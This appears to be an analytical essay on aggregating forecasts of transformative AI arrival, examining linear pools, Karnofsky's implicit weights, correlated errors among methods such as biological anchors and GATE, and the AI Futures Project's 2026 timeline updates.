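Whole brain emulation is the clearest case where a linear pool is unsuitable, because it is a separate route to transformative AI and can succeed whether or not another route does. If biological anchors gives a 47% chance by 2050 and emulation gives 25%, the chance that at least one succeeds is at least 47%, and would be 60% if the two were independent. A linear pool of the two gives a figure between 25% and 47%, whatever the weights. Epoch AI recognized part of this problem. It suggested treating the emulation model as a limit on how late transformative AI could arrive if machine learning fails or proves very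 slow, and noted that the two routes are probably not independent. The emulation model has little effect on the combined result because its average weight is only 0.03.

Semi-informative priors carry far more weight, and they probably do not compete with biological anchors. Davidson offered his result as a starting point that other evidence could move in either direction. In an appendix, he advises readers who find Cotra's report convincing to move towards her probabilities, and those who trust expert surveys to move towards the surveys. Evidence that AGI is not imminent should lower the estimate. When Davidson assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%.

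A reader who fully accepted Cotra's biological anchors model would have no reason to keep 28% of the weight on a prior that ignores her evidence. A reader who only partly trusted the model could still take a weighted average, with the prior as the fallback if the model is wrong. The arithmetic would be the same as Epoch AI's, but the reader would weight Cotra's model by how much they trust it and give the rest of the weight to the prior.

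Epoch AI's staff were instead judging whether the prior's assumptions were accurate. That is an odd test, since Davidson says explicitly that AI research is not literally a series of trials and that the framework doesn't need it to be. Epoch AI also described its models as "prior-forming", which is hard to reconcile with a formula that treats them as competing accounts of the world. The fallback reading seems to me the best defence of the pool, though it would need new weights.

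### Rebuilding Karnofsky's forecast

Karnofsky avoided this problem by using Davidson's report as a check on plausibility, but he did not state what weights he gave the evidence behind his own probabilities. In 2022 a red team, a group formed to find faults in his argument, tried to reconstruct those weights using the three reports in his table that gave probabilities by year: the survey of AI researchers, biological anchors and the semi-informative priors.

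The team fitted a lognormal and a log-uniform curve to each report's probabilities for 2036 and 2100. It then combined the three reports in two ways, which it called "mean" and "aggregated". This gave four combined forecasts to compare with Karnofsky's.

| Forecast | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, lognormal | 19% | 39% | 74% |
| Mean, log-uniform | 19% | 40% | 74% |
| Aggregated, lognormal | 8% | 27% | 77% |
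| Aggregated, log-uniform | 18% | 41% | 80% |
| Karnofsky | over 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |

The choice of curve made almost no difference with the "mean" method, but with the other method it moved the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 8% to 18%, although the curves went through the same points. Nothing in the three reports establishes which curve is right, so whoever combines the results has to choose, and that choice can affect the answer as much as a disagreement about AI.

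The team concluded that Karnofsky's forecast was consistent with the reports. That is fair as a rough check, but his 50% by 2060 is higher than all four combined forecasts, and his two thirds by 2100 is lower than all of them. He may have had good reasons to expect TAI sooner than the reports implied if it came this century, and to give more probability to it never coming. Readers can't tell whether he did without weights or an explanation of how he got from the reports to his figures. The team asked him for that explanation and suggested stating the weight on each source, in words if not in numbers.

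Even with explicit weights, the combined forecast would have left out some of the uncertainty, because the curves used only each report's best guess. Cotra's best guess for 2036 was 18%, but she thought anything from about 2% to 45% might be defensible. The plausible medians in her report alone ranged from about 2040 (most aggressive) to about 2090 (most conservative), which is wider than the spread across the team's four combinations.

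### Planning without a combined date

In a 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues suggest that decision-makers ask what picture of technological change lies behind each forecast, and then use the different pictures as scenarios. They advise against treating each forecast as an independent data point to average. They compare this approach to defence planning, where a government prepares for a war over Taiwan without first settling how likely one is, because the event is plausible and the consequences would be severe.

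The forecasts reflect three broad positions. Scaling maximalists expect larger versions of current systems, along with AI's own help in research, to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. A second camp thinks deep learning needs new ideas first, which could take until the 2030s or well past 2050. Economic sceptics may accept an early date for the technology but expect businesses and institutions to adopt it slowly, delaying the economic transformation until the 2040s or later. These positions differ on observable questions, such as whether bigger models keep improving and how much AI research AI systems do themselves. An average date hides these differences. A planner who chose 2089, for example, would be preparing for a year that none of Epoch AI's five models singles out.

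Sarma and colleagues also propose setting triggers in advance for revisiting any policy that assumes a late arrival. The triggers are AI systems being able to complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. The review rates the general movement towards earlier dates as a signal of high robustness, and specific predicted dates as a signal of low robustness.

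This works best for measures that are worth taking under every scenario, such as building the expertise to evaluate AI systems. Other measures are useful only if TAI comes soon, and Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that preparing too early has drawbacks, including money diverted from present problems and rules that favour large companies over start-ups. Deciding how much to spend on such measures still requires judging how likely TAI is to arrive soon. A grantmaker dividing a fixed budget between these measures and longer-term work gives weights to the scenarios, at least implicitly.

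## What agreement is worth when the methods share inputs

Averaging several forecasts helps because separate errors partly cancel. If one method puts the date too early and another puts it too late, the average will probably be closer than either. But if all the methods share an error, the average will have it too, no matter how many methods are included.

The quantity that matters is the correlation between the methods' errors, r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Suppose n estimates all have the same error variance, σ², and every pair has correlation r. The error variance of their average is:

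σ² × (1 + (n−1)r) ÷ n

For m independent estimates, it would be σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that would be just as accurate:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n−1)r)

Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* credits this formula to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). Five estimates with r = 0.6 are worth 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5 independent ones. Adding more estimates barely helps, because even an unlimited number would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7.

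Correlations this high are normal among economists. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) used more than fifty years of forecasts by US professionals to estimate r at 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation and 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth. At the shortest horizon, averaging five inflation forecasts cut the mean squared error by about a third, and averaging fifteen by only 39%. For growth, averaging five cut it by just 16%.

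Nobody has measured r for the methods that forecast transformative AI (TAI). Diebold and colleagues could measure r for economists because the economists made forecasts every quarter and later learned the outcomes. TAI will arrive at most once, which would reveal only one error for each method, too few to estimate a correlation.

Close agreement isn't evidence of a low r either, because the spread of the forecasts reflects only the errors the methods don't share. Suppose five methods give dates with a standard deviation of 10 years. We would expect that spread if each method had a typical error of 10 years and r were 0, and the average would then typically be off by about 4.5 years. We would expect the same spread if each method had a typical error of 20 years and r were 0.75, but the average would then typically be off by about 18 years.

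### Where the methods get their inputs

Without a measured r, the best available evidence is the source of each method's numbers. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson modelled the path from AI that can automate a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. His median date for AGI was 2043, against 2053 for Cotra's biological anchors. These dates roughly agree, but both depend on Cotra's probability distribution for the computation needed to train AGI, so an error in that distribution would make both wrong. The ten-year difference comes from Davidson's other assumptions, including higher spending on training and AI speeding up its own development.

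The same number appears in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model that simulates how investment in AI leads to automation and growth, which fund more investment. Its default requirement for automating every task is 10^36.5 operations, which Epoch AI took from Cotra, and its range of 10^33 to 10^41 is based on her distribution. Epoch AI also used Davidson's idea of a gap in computation between AI that starts to affect the economy and AI that can do everything, and it used Carlsmith's estimate for the brain to set how much computation a trained AI needs to do the hardest tasks. Users can change all of these values, but with its defaults GATE is partly based on biological anchors.

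Davidson's semi-informative priors are more independent, but the version that counts growth in computation as trials relies on a forecast of that growth, as biological anchors does.

The people behind the methods also overlap. Six of the nine pieces of work in Karnofsky's 2021 table came from Open Philanthropy. Davidson thanked Cotra, Carlsmith and Karnofsky in his 2023 report, and staff at Epoch AI programmed his model. But he also thanked Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of biological anchors, so these contacts don't guarantee agreement.

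Readers raised the problem when Epoch AI published its review. One commented that Karnofsky and Cotra influenced each other heavily, and that Metaculus and Samotsvety already took biological anchors into account. This reader saw a "severe echo chamber effect" and gave much more weight to outside views such as the semi-informative priors. Another reader praised the review but wished it were easier to tell how independent the approaches were.

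Some theory supports giving extra weight to the outlier. Broomell and Budescu cite work by Robin Hogarth showing that adding experts who lower the average correlation within the group helps more than adding the most accurate individuals. But a forecast can also be independent because it leaves out relevant evidence, as the semi-informative priors do.

Sarma and colleagues are more positive about agreement. Surveys, prediction markets and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates, and they argue that this consistency "across independent methods strengthens the signal", although all the methods have significant limitations. They are partly right, since the researchers surveyed did not get their answers from Cotra's spreadsheet. But people using all these methods were watching the same AI systems improve. If that is why the dates moved, the shift may be very good evidence, but it should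 be counted once rather than three times. Sarma and colleagues also say that current forecasting relies on a narrow set of methods and disciplines, which is hard to reconcile with calling those methods independent.

### The error Cotra and Davidson shared

By 2025 there was enough data to check one of the inputs. Cotra and Davidson had both expected algorithms to become roughly 30% more efficient each year. According to Astral Codex Ten, the actual figure was 200%, a tripling every year. Cotra had relied on a study of an image-recognition task that had become easy. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to improve. Both forecasters were fairly close on spending and hardware prices, but their smaller errors there also made their forecast dates later.

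In 2025 John Crox re-ran Davidson's 2023 model with newer data from Epoch AI. Crox estimated that effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original. Astral Codex Ten, which relies on Crox's work, gives 10.7-fold for the update and 3.6-fold for the original. Part of the mismatch may arise because the original rate changes over time. In a simple version of Davidson's model, effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first and about 2.5-fold later.

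The table applies the waiting-time formula for biological anchors to a gap of twelve orders of magnitude.

| Source of the growth rates | Original rate | Wait | Updated rate | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crox | 2.5-fold | 30 years | 12-fold | 11 years |
| Astral Codex Ten | 3.6-fold | 22 years | 10.7-fold | 12 years |

The two accounts disagree about the size of the error, but with either updated rate, a gap that existed in 2020 closes around 2031. Averaging Cotra's 2053 with Davidson's 2043 gives 2048, but doesn't correct an error in both dates.

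Crox's re-run moved the date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to about 2030, and faster growth explains only part of that shift. The new growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034. Crox also judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which implied that full automation needed about 2 × 10^32 operations instead of 10^36. That change alone moved the date to 2032. With both changes the model gave late 2028, and Crox averaged three scenarios, most of which assumed that growth would slow, to get 2030. Astral Codex Ten attributes the whole shift to Epoch AI's data and leaves out the second change, which is much less certain, since Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data.

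The best reason to compare models that share a structure is that changing one input at a time shows how many years each one moves the forecast. Forecasters can then trace a disagreement about dates to a particular number. Kokotajlo, for example, replaced the values he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of around 2030.

Yudkowsky replied that if the same framework can produce 2030 or 2050, the date comes from the forecaster's intuition. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. To the extent that they do, agreement between someone's model and their judgment is worth very little.

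Yudkowsky had also objected to Cotra's report when it was new. He distrusted the anchors and argued that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, somebody would probably find a better way of building AI first, making the calculation irrelevant. He warned that a long report full of alternative calculations would give the result more authority than it deserved. Astral Codex Ten concludes that no such new approach has appeared, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, because deep learning itself succeeded sooner.

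Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms of biological anchors but defended the method as a way to bound the date. On Cotra's figures, developers could afford by 2060 to train models ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take huge amounts of computation to attempt even once. He would therefore be mildly surprised if TAI had not arrived by then, and would find it hard to understand anyone who put the chance of its arrival below 25% or above 75%. For 2036, his range was 10% to 50%. He also conceded that the method gave people who expected TAI soon on other grounds no reason to change their minds.

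Correcting the underestimate of algorithmic progress strengthens the case against very late dates and weakens the case against early ones, because faster progress makes enormous training runs affordable sooner. If the gap closes in about 2031, a probability above 50% for TAI by 2036 is easy to defend. So biological anchors provided a reasonably good argument that TAI probably won't take much longer than a few decades, but a poor one that it probably won't come sooner.

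### Shared inputs or a common surprise

Many people besides Cotra and Davidson underestimated AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic. Todd thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

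Some of the misses were large. In August 2025, Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a large survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026.

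Shared inputs can't explain much of this. Members of the public don't use Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, and most superforecasters presumably didn't use her model to predict revenue. A better explanation is that the same development surprised all of them. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. His own forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He had also misread how benchmark scores improve. They tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

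Shared inputs and unexpected events both raise r, so they affect the accuracy of an average in the same way. Forecasters can remove a shared input by estimating the number in another way, but no choice of method protects them all from an event that nobody expected. The forecasts Todd scored also cover the same short period, so a dozen misses in the same direction may be closer to one observation than to twelve. They are weak evidence that forecasters will still underestimate the pace of progress in 2030. Forecasters also did not underestimate everything, since most correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

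### The AI Futures Project's forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project's model depends on an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated this in three ways: from the time horizon of AI systems, from how much AI speeds up software engineers, and from AI revenue. All three gave similar dates, which surprised them. They called this "a somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness but said they were still very uncertain.

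The agreement may be worth slightly less than it appears. The three estimates all feed into the same model, so an error elsewhere in it affects every date. The evidence is also correlated, because a better AI system tends to have a longer time horizon, help engineers more and earn more money. Broomell and Budescu found that correlation between pieces of evidence is central to why experts agree. If the evidence moves together, weighing it differently changes the result little.

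The forecasters agreed much less than the methods did. Their median dates for an Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland. These opinions were not fully separate, since Kokotajlo had deferred to Lifland, among others, when estimating how quickly the speedup was growing.

Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a large speedup by November below 4%. This is a serious failure of the model that all three methods relied on, and their agreement had not revealed it. It does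 not refute the date on which they had agreed, because the pace of progress is a different quantity.

For the November update, Lifland and colleagues used a new set of methods to predict when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

| Method | Predicted date | Main evidence |
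|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 | METR's estimate for Anthropic |
| Trend in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 | recent pace of AI progress |
| Davidson's toy model | 2027 | assumes AI can drive rapid progress through software alone |
| Trend in speedup per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 | recent speedup, partly self-reported |
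| Trend in how much research is automated | late 2027 | a graph from Anthropic |
| Trend in self-reported speedup | mid-2028 | reports by people who use AI at work |

The six methods give dates within about a year and a half of each other, but most of them appear to share evidence about one company, Anthropic. Two use such evidence explicitly. The two that use self-reported speedups probably do as well, since the self-reports used in August came mainly from Anthropic's employees. The research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and it relies on the recent acceleration, which METR had estimated at Anthropic. Only Davidson's toy model has no obvious link to the company, and its date depends on a strong assumption. If the correlation r between the methods' errors were 0.8, the six methods would be worth 1.2 independent estimates. METR also said it would not be surprised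 if the true overall speedup were anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and a figure near the bottom of that range would probably make several of the dates later.

Partly dependent evidence can still be useful. When Lifland and colleagues also required their model to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, its predictions moved later. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, an experimental study of how well people estimate correlations, found that averaging several methods improved accuracy, with diminishing returns, but that adding experts generally helped much more. Forecasting AI is a very different task, but the result suggests that a seventh method from the same team may be worth less than a forecast from someone outside it.
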